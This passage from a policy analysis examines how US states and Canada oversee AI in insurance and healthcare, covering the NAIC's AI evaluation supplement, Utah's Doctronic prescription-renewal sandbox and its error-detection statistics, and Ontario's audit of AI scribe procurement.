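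The federal review covers only a handful of models, and it does not determine whether a particular use by a Colorado landlord or a Texas hospital is acceptable. The Senate bill would at least write a power to block releases into statute and give companies a clear route to court.

### Insurance: a common test made by the states

State insurance regulators have built a shared evaluation without waiting for the federal government. Congress left insurance regulation largely to the states in 1945, and state commissioners have long used the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) to write model texts that each state may adopt, change or ignore. In December 2023 the NAIC issued a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Connecticut adopted it two months later and added an annual certification that the model does not require, according to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department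 Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024).

The next step was a set of questions for examiners, which the association first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and now calls the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states have piloted it since March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Most chose between one and ten insurers, and two contacted more than ten, according to the June minutes in NAIC (2026).

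Draft 5.0, from August, has four parts. An examiner looking at a car insurer would probably begin with Exhibit A, which covers how many AI systems the company uses in each part of its business, from marketing to claims, and how many of the models affect consumers directly or could have a material effect on its finances. If the answers show little use of AI, the examiner can stop there. Otherwise, Exhibit B covers how the company governs its systems, Exhibit C its high-risk models and Exhibit D their data. Exhibit B includes questions about whether the people who test a model are independent of those who built it, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system.

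The exhibits are a questionnaire about testing, and the examiner does not run the insurer's model. The main instructions set no error rate that should trigger an objection and instead refer the examiner to existing law on unfair trade practices, claims handling and rates. States can add or change questions, and a regulator can either set the threshold for what counts as material or accept the insurer's own. Because the exhibits supplement examinations, they mostly cover systems already in use.

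The association cannot impose any of this. Michael Humphreys, the Pennsylvania commissioner who then chaired the working group, told insurers in late 2025 that the NAIC could not bind states even to a pilot, according to the minutes in NAIC (2025). At the same meeting, David Snyder, of a trade association for property insurers, said the industry was united against a model law and preferred further guidance. In a letter in NAIC (2025), life insurers asked for a targeted, streamlined tool that protects confidentiality.

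If an insurer has already answered the questions for one state, another state may accept the same answers as long as they are still current. This mutual recognition covers only the paperwork, and each state remains free to reach its own conclusion.

It is too early to judge whether the tool improves oversight. Nicole Crockett, a Florida regulator, called the pilot effective because the participating states had worked closely together, but regulators' praise for their own project is weak evidence, and the association's meeting papers give no findings about particular insurers. The working group planned two more rounds of public comment in the autumn and a vote on the final version at the association's November meeting.

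Connecticut is already going further on its own. In December 2026 it proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and would require insurers to be able to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). The association's plan for the pilot had left every state free to go further on its own (NAIC 2026).

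## Utah's approval of AI prescription renewals

Unlike most American states, Utah approves particular uses of AI before they begin. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the state's regulatory sandbox, where each agreement covers a single company's product. The best-known participant is Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The state announced the programme in January 2026 as the country's first to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

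### A device or a doctor?

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually regulates medical devices, while states regulate practitioners. Doctronic's chatbot could fall under either because it is a company's product that does a doctor's job, interviewing a patient, weighing the answers and ordering a drug. Doctronic's executives consider it part of the practice of medicine, which would leave it to the states. They would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," said Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder.

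Doctronic's position under federal law becomes harder to defend as the pilot goes on. Software intended for treating disease is normally a medical device. In 2016 Congress made an exception for software that gives recommendations to health professionals, as long as they can check the reasons themselves. Doctronic can plausibly claim that exception while a doctor approves every renewal, but once the system sends prescriptions to pharmacies by itself, no professional receives a recommendation.

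FDA guidance places software that advises patients instead of professionals outside the exception, but the agency has not publicly settled how that applies to Doctronic. Utah maintains that its pilots affect only state law and leave the FDA's authority intact. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permits it needs and showing them to the Office on request, but it does not require an FDA decision before the company starts.

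### What Utah agreed to

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms and, despite its title, is the signed version. The Office, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025.

In the main waiver, the licensing division promised not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic's renewals as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The division also relaxed some telehealth rules, so the AI does not have to give patients their medical records. It will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled. Patients keep their right to sue.

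A patient who wants a renewal opens an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If the records show a newer dose or schedule, a doctor licensed in Utah takes over. Otherwise the chatbot reviews the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system orders a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply, and the pharmacist can see that it came from an AI. The charge is $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

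The original list had 192 drugs, including vitamins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The AI cannot start a treatment or change a dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. The system must also hand over cases that involve conflicting information or exceed preset limits on complexity, but the agreement does not specify those limits.

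Doctors review less as the pilot advances.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic reports to the Office every month on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what patients complained about. If it learns that a renewal caused harm, it must report that too. Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the waived laws then apply again. If Doctronic breaks its obligations and cannot produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses. No set number of errors or injuries stops the pilot automatically.

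The signed agreement has no insurance clause, although Doctronic must protect the state from claims arising from the pilot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, participating companies must either self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI. Doctronic says it has such a policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI prescriber bears the responsibility that a signing doctor normally would.

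### What moves the pilot forward

The 250 and 1,000 figures appear in Doctronic's own proposal, which the state attached to the agreement. The agreement also lists what to measure during the first phase, but sets no pass mark for any of it: the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with the AI, and how often a prescription reaches the pharmacy. China's chatbot standard does set a pass mark, of 90%, although the company chooses the questions.

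According to the Office's published answers, a company may propose benchmarks, but the Office and the licensing division must approve them, and a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric rate of agreement with doctors before it advances. Doctronic's original agreement sets no such rate. In practice, the threshold was a number of cases plus the Office's judgement that the results were good enough.

Under the original rule, the pilot could have advanced after 250 prescriptions of any kind, such as blood pressure tablets and contraceptives, without a doctor checking a single renewal of a blood thinner. The Office has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and still needs the Office's approval. This is a clear improvement, although counting prescriptions instead of patients slightly weakens it. Many patients return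 almost at once for a second or third renewal, according to Doctronic's other chief executive, Matt Pavelle, in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The 250 prescriptions in a group may therefore come from far fewer than 250 people.

### Could 250 reviews reveal a rare error?

Suppose the system makes a serious mistake, such as renewing a blood thinner for someone who has started to bleed internally, once in every 1,000 renewals. The chance that 250 reviewed cases include at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. The table shows the chance for other error rates, and for all 1,250 cases that doctors would have reviewed in the first two phases of the original plan.

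| How often the error happens | Chance of seeing it in 250 reviews | Chance of seeing it in 1,250 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 renewals | 92% | Over 99% |
| Once in 1,000 | 22% | 71% |
| Once in 10,000 | 2% | 12% |

Reviewing 250 renewals would probably reveal frequent serious errors but miss rare ones. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. It would take about 3,000 reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that happens once in 1,000 renewals. These figures assume that the reviewing doctor notices every mistake.

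Doctors may also review fewer cases after the first phase than the agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, while the agreement has doctors check all of them. If doctors reviewed only 10% of those 1,000 cases, they would have seen about 350 cases across the first two phases instead of 1,250, and the chance of catching the one-in-1,000 error would be about 30%. By the third phase, 10,000 renewals would contain about ten such errors. A 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample a 65% chance. The state would then depend heavily on pharmacists and patients to report problems.

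Changes to the software also weaken the evidence. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors judged some of its refusals too cautious. That may help patients, but the cases already reviewed would then come from an earlier version, and the agreement does not require the count of reviewed cases to restart.

None of this proves that the system is less safe than a doctor. Nobody has good figures on how often doctors make serious mistakes when renewing prescriptions, so Utah has no human error rate to use as a target. But to show that the AI is as safe as a doctor on rare, serious errors, a pilot would need thousands of reviewed cases and probably a comparison group of patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions as usual.

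### The medical board's objection

In its proposal, Doctronic promised to share its results with the state medical board and presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. The board found out about the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members (eight doctors and three physician assistants) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In their letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026), they argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

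The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) gives its reasons. Medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes, and the state had adopted a number of them. A doctor was still approving every renewal, so the state considered the pilot as safe as ordinary care. The state also argued that the board's role was only advisory and that its members had sidestepped the open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

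The state was right that little could go wrong while doctors approved each renewal. But the board was mainly concerned about renewals without a doctor, and suspending the pilot before that point would have done patients little harm. The state replied that the company would have to show "consistent safety" before moving to those later phases, but it set no numerical standard for this. The board also had the stronger argument about process. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that members had effectively been told they had no say. The five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists, and none was a doctor.

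The claim that every refill needs a doctor's judgement is easier to dispute. Clinics often process renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval. However, doctors let prescriptions expire partly to bring patients in for check-ups, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and easy renewals remove that prompt. Doctronic's agreement preserves some of it by limiting the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician.

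The state has since given the board more of a role. A joint working group now comments on proposals before approval. In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the board, the Office asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals.

### What the results show

The state released results from the pilot's first five months in May. The AI recommended renewing about 72% of requests and referred the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the others. They thought 69% of the referrals were right and 31% were too cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

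When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor found the AI's decision appropriate. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the second reviews could only raise the agreement rate, since nobody rechecked the renewals the first doctor had accepted. Both doctors also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so neither could easily spot something the patient had forgotten to mention.

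The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed it. In March, according to Stanford's summary, there were no plans for an independent evaluation, but the Office has since begun one. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians objected more broadly that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the tool is safe to work independently. That is correct for the rare errors in the table above, because a system could agree with doctors 99% of the time and still make its few mistakes on the patients most at risk.

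Doctronic graded the seriousness of disagreements on a published scale for medical risk. After about three months, the cases it had reported ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

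The Office acknowledges that after three months it had no robust evidence that the pilot helped patients, because it had left most measurements of benefit until later. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more convenience for pharmacists. It also says it cannot yet be confident how safe or effective the system is for the wider population, partly because people who choose a chatbot may differ from those who do not.

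The evidence before launch was even weaker. Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video and phone consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote the study. It also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions, since treating a new sore throat raises different questions from renewing a heart drug that someone has taken for five years.

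### The missing health record

A pharmacy database can show that a patient collected a drug. It cannot show that the patient's kidneys have since got worse. On 6 May the Office considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record before renewing anything. In Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) it compared three options:

- **A hard requirement.** No renewal without either the record or a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician.
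- **A soft requirement.** Doctronic must recommend one of the two, and record the reason if the patient declines.
- **No change.**

The Office recommended the soft requirement because a hard rule might shut out the people the pilot is supposed to help. By one estimate, about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The memorandum also says that emergency departments and telehealth companies often prescribe without a full record. It says these comparisons are limited, since an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a long record matters most in chronic illness, which is all the pilot covers.

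The Office argues, weakly, that a record would add little because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposes requiring current laboratory values on file before renewals of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and it asks for blood tests for people on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. The list also includes thyroid medicine, which doctors normally adjust by blood test. For blood thinners, the proposed rule comes close to requiring a record in practice, since the laboratory results have to come from somewhere. This is one of the Office's main arguments.

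The memorandum also proposed a list of questions about bleeding before each blood-thinner renewal, regular doctor's visits, and a ban on automatic renewal of short steroid courses. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and Utah has since removed both it and a headache remedy containing the barbiturate butalbital. The Office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service under which it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop applying its damages cap, which could be as low as $200, to renewals. The original agreement left patients free to sue, but Doctronic's terms could have made it much harder for them to win.

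### Where the pilots stand

Doctronic was still in its first phase in August 2026, seven months after launch, with doctors approving every renewal. Its original term ended in October. According to the Office's published answers, the Office decides on any continuation, but the answers do not include such a decision.

Other companies have followed. In April, Utah let Legion Health's AI renew a limited set of psychiatric drugs that a clinician had already prescribed, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). In October it announced three more pilots:

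- **Nolla Health** diagnoses mild or moderate acne in adults and prescribes creams and gels for it. It is the first of Utah's pilots in which an AI can start a treatment.
- **August AI** will authorise routine refills.
- **Expect Fitness** will design pelvic floor therapy plans for women.

The last two had not begun when the announcement came out, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The Office also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, both large health systems in the state, to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

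Nolla's conditions are stricter than Doctronic's first set. Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes by itself for 500 patients, with a doctor checking its work afterwards each day, and later only a weekly sample is reviewed. According to the Office, a pilot of this type can advance only if doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI never misses a "hard stop", such as pregnancy. A severe injury would automatically restore full review by doctors. The Office's general description differs from the reported plan on some details, including how many doctors check each early prescription, so the exact safeguards are uncertain.

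Acne cream is a sensible place to try this, because mistakes rarely do lasting damage. Nolla reports that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, a small margin above the 95% mark. The federal question is harder for Nolla than for Doctronic, because the 2016 exception does not cover software that analyses medical images, and Nolla's system works partly from photographs of the patient's face. It may therefore be a device even while doctors approve every prescription. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether it needed FDA review before it started. Gerke also noted that a state sandbox cannot waive federal requirements.

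### A bill that would require two approvals

A bill in Congress would separate federal approval of AI prescribing products from state approval of their deployment. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025, after proposing a similar bill in 2023. Under federal law, a pharmacist may normally dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed to prescribe it. The bill would let an AI system count as that practitioner if the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the product and the state has authorised it to prescribe the drug in question.

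Under this route, Doctronic would have had to convince the FDA before its AI could prescribe on its own. Federal reviewers would have examined the company's evidence, including the urgent-care study, and could have asked for tests on actual renewals. Other states could then have relied on that review instead of doing their own. Utah would still have chosen the drugs and decided when a patient must see a doctor.

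Utah's own approval might not have been enough either, because the bill requires authorisation under a state statute. The agreement with Doctronic rests on a statute, but the agreement only suspends enforcement for a year and states that it is not an approval of the company's technology. Utah's legislature might have had to authorise AI prescribing outright.

But the bill would open a new route without closing the one Utah uses. Every renewal in the state's pilots carries a licensed doctor's name, even when the doctor never sees the case. Doctronic could have kept arguing that the doctor is the prescriber and the AI only an aid, and it would have needed neither new approval. To prevent this, Congress would have to define how much a doctor must do for a prescription to count as the doctor's own, or the FDA would have to treat the software as a device and enforce its existing rules.

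The strongest objection to requiring FDA approval first is delay, since the agency needs evidence from real patients and Utah's sandbox is one way to collect it. But the FDA has its own route for trials of unapproved devices, with ethical review and informed consent. In its slides for the medical board, the Office suggested a long-term model close to the bill's. The FDA would evaluate an AI's training, and the state would then supervise it in a "digital residency", like a newly qualified doctor. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for common standards that an AI must meet before it practises. In the present pilots, supervised practice has come before FDA evaluation. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take office in January 2027.

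## Canada: federal device licences and provincial approval of AI note-taking tools

Canada separates approving a medical device from approving its use more clearly than Utah's pilots do. Health Canada, the federal health department, licenses devices for sale, and the provinces, which run health services, decide what to adopt. Software that reads scans goes through both stages, but *AI scribes*, programs that listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's note, mostly do not go through federal licensing. A purchasing agency therefore became the main official check on them in Ontario, the most populous province. In May 2026, the province's auditor reported that this check had been loose.

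### What a federal licence covers

Health Canada ranks medical devices by risk from Class I, the lowest, to Class IV. With some exceptions, manufacturers need a licence before they can import, sell or advertise a Class II, III or IV machine-learning device in Canada, according to *Pre-Market Considerations For Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken. For Classes III and IV, they must also submit clinical evidence, such as validation studies.

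Under Health Canada's *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025), a manufacturer should describe how its software works, how much it does without a clinician, what data trained it and how the company will monitor it after sale. The manufacturer should also explain why its data are representative of Canadian patients and medical practice, including differences in skin colour and sex. The risks to consider include missed findings, clinicians trusting the software too much, and generated text that is false or made up.

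The guidance sets no performance threshold. Health Canada lists information to consider and bases the evidence it requires on the device's risk, so a manufacturer with unusual evidence can argue its case. But an outsider cannot tell from the guidance how many missed strokes would be too many.

AI software also tends to change after approval. Normally a manufacturer must apply to amend its licence before making a significant change. Under the 2025 guidance it can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. For example, a company might plan to retrain software that reads scans if its accuracy slips when hospitals replace their scanners. Once Health Canada has approved the plan, the company can retrain the software without applying again. It cannot use the plan to extend the software to a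 new disease or purpose.

The department can also attach conditions to a licence, such as requiring the manufacturer to submit the results of further tests, so federal oversight can continue after the sale.

A licence doesn't oblige anyone to buy the device. A provincial body or Canada's Drug Agency, a national body that advises governments on drugs and medical technology, may assess whether a device is worth adopting. Both consider benefits, costs and how the device fits into hospitals, as well as safety. They give advice, and a province, a regional health authority or a single hospital makes the final decision.

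### One stroke tool in three provinces

RapidAI, a Californian company's software for reading brain scans, shows how far apart those decisions can be. When a clot blocks a major artery in the brain, doctors can sometimes remove it by thrombectomy, but only some patients benefit, and brain tissue dies during the delay. The original program, RAPID, processes *CT perfusion* scans, which show how much tissue has died and how much doctors could still save. Newer modules check for a blocked artery or bleeding in the brain.

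Federal approval came first. MPO (2018), a trade magazine for device makers, published the company's announcement that Canada had approved the original software. By March 2024, the expanded platform held a Class III licence.

Ontario then assessed the perfusion software. Ontario Health's *Automated CT Perfusion Imaging to Aid in the Selection of Patients* explains that MRI is more accurate, but small and rural hospitals do not always have it. In its final recommendation, *Imagerie de perfusion en tomodensitométrie automatisée pour aider à la sélection*, the provincial agency supported public funding of thrombectomy within 24 hours of a stroke and called automated perfusion imaging an important tool for choosing patients. The health ministry endorsed the recommendation.

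The province also negotiated a purchasing agreement with standard prices. Any interested Ontario hospital may use it, according to CorHealth Ontario's *Resource Package*, which the province's stroke network produced to encourage adoption. Hospitals still have to secure their own funding. In Chatham, in the south-west of the province, the hospital's charitable foundation paid (Sarnia News Today, 2025). Brightshores, a hospital group further north, said nearly 50% of Ontario stroke sites were already using the software.

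*RapidAI for Stroke Detection* (Canada's Drug Agency, 2024) reviewed the newer modules. The agency's expert panel had two cohort studies and 11 studies of diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians using the software caught 92% of brain bleeds, but the studies were small and the true figure could be anywhere from 78% to 98%. Radiologists may have reported faster with the software. The agency found no evidence on deaths, harm to patients or costs.

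The panel therefore declined to recommend for or against new adoption. It said hospitals already using the modules should keep a clinician reading every scan and collect evidence, especially in places with few stroke specialists. The panel thought the software might help most there, but nobody had shown that it did.

Ontario's approval does not conflict with the national panel's inconclusive finding, because the panel did not review perfusion imaging. But Ontario's purchasing agreement includes an optional menu of extra applications, so a hospital that buys the product may be able to add functions that the provincial committee never assessed.

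In British Columbia, regional health authorities adopted AI stroke software at different times. Island Health, which covers Vancouver Island, began using it in August 2023 at hospitals in four areas, all sending images to specialists in Victoria. Island Health's *Time is neurons* credits years of advocacy by a local stroke doctor for the approval and funding, and does not name the product. Vancouver Coastal Health later put RapidAI into three hospitals whose patients must travel by ambulance, sometimes by air, to Vancouver for a thrombectomy.

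That second decision became public in November 2025, almost a year after the national panel had declined to make a recommendation either way. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2025) cited studies in which AI cut stroke treatment times by up to 35 minutes. That is the best case, and the panel had found the evidence on RapidAI's effect on treatment times very uncertain. But the panel wanted more evidence from hospitals like these, so the decision is defensible if the health authority records patient outcomes.

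Quebec was more cautious. Its health ministry asked INESSS, the province's assessment institute, to survey AI for medical imaging. INESSS's *Intelligence artificielle en imagerie médicale* (2025) lists 16 tools that England's assessment body had cleared for use while hospitals gather more data. Only five held a Canadian licence, including just one of the three stroke tools, RapidAI. Federal licensing thus limits which tools a province can choose, as it did with AI scan readers in Australia.

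The specialists INESSS consulted saw more immediate value in tools for breast cancer and broken bones. Some thought Quebec should first standardise the incompatible systems its hospitals use to store images. That objection has little to do with whether RapidAI works, so a federal reviewer would have no reason to consider it.

### Why scribes skip the federal stage

AI scribes generally fall outside Health Canada's device framework, according to a participant at a June 2026 meeting summarised in *Scaling Up* (2026), by the Toronto think tank C.D. Howe Institute. Device rules cover software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, whereas a scribe's stated purpose is paperwork.

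The distinction between AI scribes and licensed devices is weaker than it looks. Another doctor may rely on the note months later to treat the patient, so a wrong drug in it can do as much harm as a misread scan. Health Canada asks makers of licensed devices to consider the risk of invented output, but a scribe with that fault usually faces no federal review.

Ontario's health ministry wanted doctors to have AI scribes, partly to reduce paperwork, and helped pay for the programme. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran a competition with help from the ministry, Ontario Health and OntarioMD, which helps doctors use digital tools. The winners went onto a *vendor of record* list, from which clinics and hospitals can buy without running their own competition. The list took effect on 27 April 2025 and lasts three years.

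Bidding had two stages:

1. Each vendor declared that its product met the mandatory requirements, for instance on security and on producing complete notes.
2. Vendors that made those declarations received scores out of 530 on a longer set of criteria, and needed 371 to get onto the list.

Under Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, a scribe should transcribe within 30 seconds, tell apart the patient, the doctor and anyone else in the room, and let the doctor edit the note. It may not use patients' information to train the vendor's models. It must warn the doctor if it failed to process part of the conversation. This warning is sensible, but it would probably miss a detail that the software transcribed correctly and then left out of its summary.

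Clinicians can choose a product that isn't on the list, or none, so the agency controls access to a convenient purchasing route but not to the market. In practice, the list has more influence than its optional status suggests. Ontario family doctors Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff write in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that physicians had been told approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage." A busy family doctor could reasonably take that to mean that somebody had checked the products against those requirements.

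### What two recordings revealed

Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, examined the competition as part of a wider audit, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). According to the audit, Supply Ontario tested accuracy by giving every bidder the same two recordings of simulated appointments. Each vendor ran them through its own software, without the evaluators watching, and sent back the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

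Spence's staff reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 vendors that Supply Ontario had approved. All 20 had made at least one type of error.

| Error in the notes | Vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key mental-health details missing in at least one test | 17 |
| Mental-health details missing in both tests | 6 |

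The invented content included referrals to therapy and blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Some notes included "no masses found", although masses were never discussed. This kind of invention is particularly hard to catch later because it reads like a normal examination result.

Omissions were even more common. If the 17 vendors include the six that failed both tests, 23 of the 40 notes left out something important about the patient's mental health. But the 40 notes came from only two conversations. One may have been unusually hard to summarise, and neither can represent the range of accents, illnesses and interruptions in a real clinic, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary appointments.

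As with Utah's 250 reviews, a clean result would not have proved much. A scribe that made a serious mistake in one appointment out of five would still have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of making none in the two recordings. The test could reveal only common faults, and it found such faults in every product.

Because Supply Ontario did not require a live demonstration, vendors could also have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. Spence's staff did not report that any vendor did this, but if one had, its product would perform worse in clinics than in the test.

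### How a scribe could reach 371 points

The evaluators noticed these mistakes, and the vendors got onto the list anyway. The scoring explains why.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Accepting the province's contract unchanged | 53 | 47 |
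| Note formats and conversations with several speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Independent security audit report | 20 | 7 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

Accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points, or about 4% of the total. Presence in Ontario, including local partnerships, ownership and headquarters location, was worth 159 points, or 30%. Signing the province's contract without changes was worth more than twice as many points as accuracy.

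None of the criteria in this stage had its own minimum score. A vendor that scored zero on accuracy (20 points), system security (63) and bias (10) could still reach 437 points, well above the 371 it needed. Zeros on the independent audit report and the threat and privacy assessments as well would lower its maximum to 407.

A vendor with no points for presence in Ontario could score at most 371, so it would have needed full marks on everything else to qualify. In principle, the scoring could admit a local company whose notes were useless and exclude a foreign one with an almost perfect product. As far as the averages show, no approved vendor was at either extreme, but an average vendor could have lost all 12 of its accuracy points and still passed with 393.

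Ontario's doctors took the result as a sign of quality, although a large share of the score measured something else. A preference for local companies is not improper in itself, since governments often use purchasing to support domestic industry and a supplier with staff nearby may answer a clinic's calls sooner.

The security checks were also weaker than the list of requirements suggests. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 submitted neither an independent audit report nor a recognised security certificate, and five submitted no threat or privacy assessments. Supply Ontario's web page still lists at least one certificate as a requirement for vendors. The competition rules appear to have been less strict, since bidders could give a date by which they could supply their documents. Evaluators also accepted vendors' word that they kept patients' data in Canada. They asked vendors to describe their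 safeguards against bias, such as bias against patients with certain accents, but did not ask for test results.

### Ontario's reply

Supply Ontario accepted most of Spence's recommendations. It will set minimum scores in future AI purchases and require the results of bias testing. It has added a requirement for a yearly independent security report to all current scribe contracts. It will also consider live demonstrations and look into requiring doctors to confirm in the software that they have reviewed each note. OntarioMD already tells doctors to check their notes, but the software did not have to record whether they had done so.

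The agency refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together gave them enough. That would be a good answer if somebody had verified that vendors met the mandatory criteria, but vendors passed that stage by declaring their own compliance. The promised minimum scores matter more than the weights. The average accuracy score was 12 out of 20, so a minimum of 14, for example, would have kept at least some of the 20 vendors off the list.

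Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for the agency, replied that the fabrications occurred during the province's review of the scribes, not in use with patients, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He was right about where the errors occurred, but a province tests a product to predict how it will behave with patients, and these products were added to the approved list.

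Will Falk, a health consultant, made a better objection in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), that the tested versions date from the procurement and there are now better ones. He added that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will check the notes. AI models have indeed improved a great deal since the procurement, so the audit reveals little about how good Ontario's scribes are today. But it does show that the approval process could not distinguish good scribes from bad ones, a flaw that newer models do not fix. Retesting the products on new recordings would show how much they have improved, and Ontario already has the evaluators to do it.

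Supply Ontario invited new vendors in January, four months before the audit came out, and the list has grown to 29 (*News and Updates*, 2026). The promised minimum scores apply to future purchases, so the newest vendors may have been added under the old scoring.

Falk also argued that without a formal programme, doctors will quietly use consumer tools. According to his figures, 28% of Canadian physicians use scribes, three-quarters of them daily. An incident in Ontario supports his argument. In September 2024, before the list existed, a former hospital employee's unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A list of checked products gives doctors a safer option, but it cannot prevent similar incidents while it is optional. A demanding test might also push more doctors towards unlisted tools unless the approved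 ones are cheap and easy to get.

### A national list with provincial choice

Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation that promotes digital health, tried a more centralised approach by offering up to 10,000 primary care clinicians free 12-month AI scribe licences, enough for roughly a fifth of the market. Krista Balenko, a vice-president at Infoway, described the programme at the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting.

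A national advisory group set the clinical, business, privacy and security requirements, drawing on Ontario's work and similar efforts in British Columbia and Nova Scotia. Members also helped test the vendors and watched live demonstrations, which Ontario had not required. The provinces and territories then chose how to use the resulting list of qualified vendors. Most let clinicians pick any vendor on it, while Nova Scotia deployed a single product across the province.

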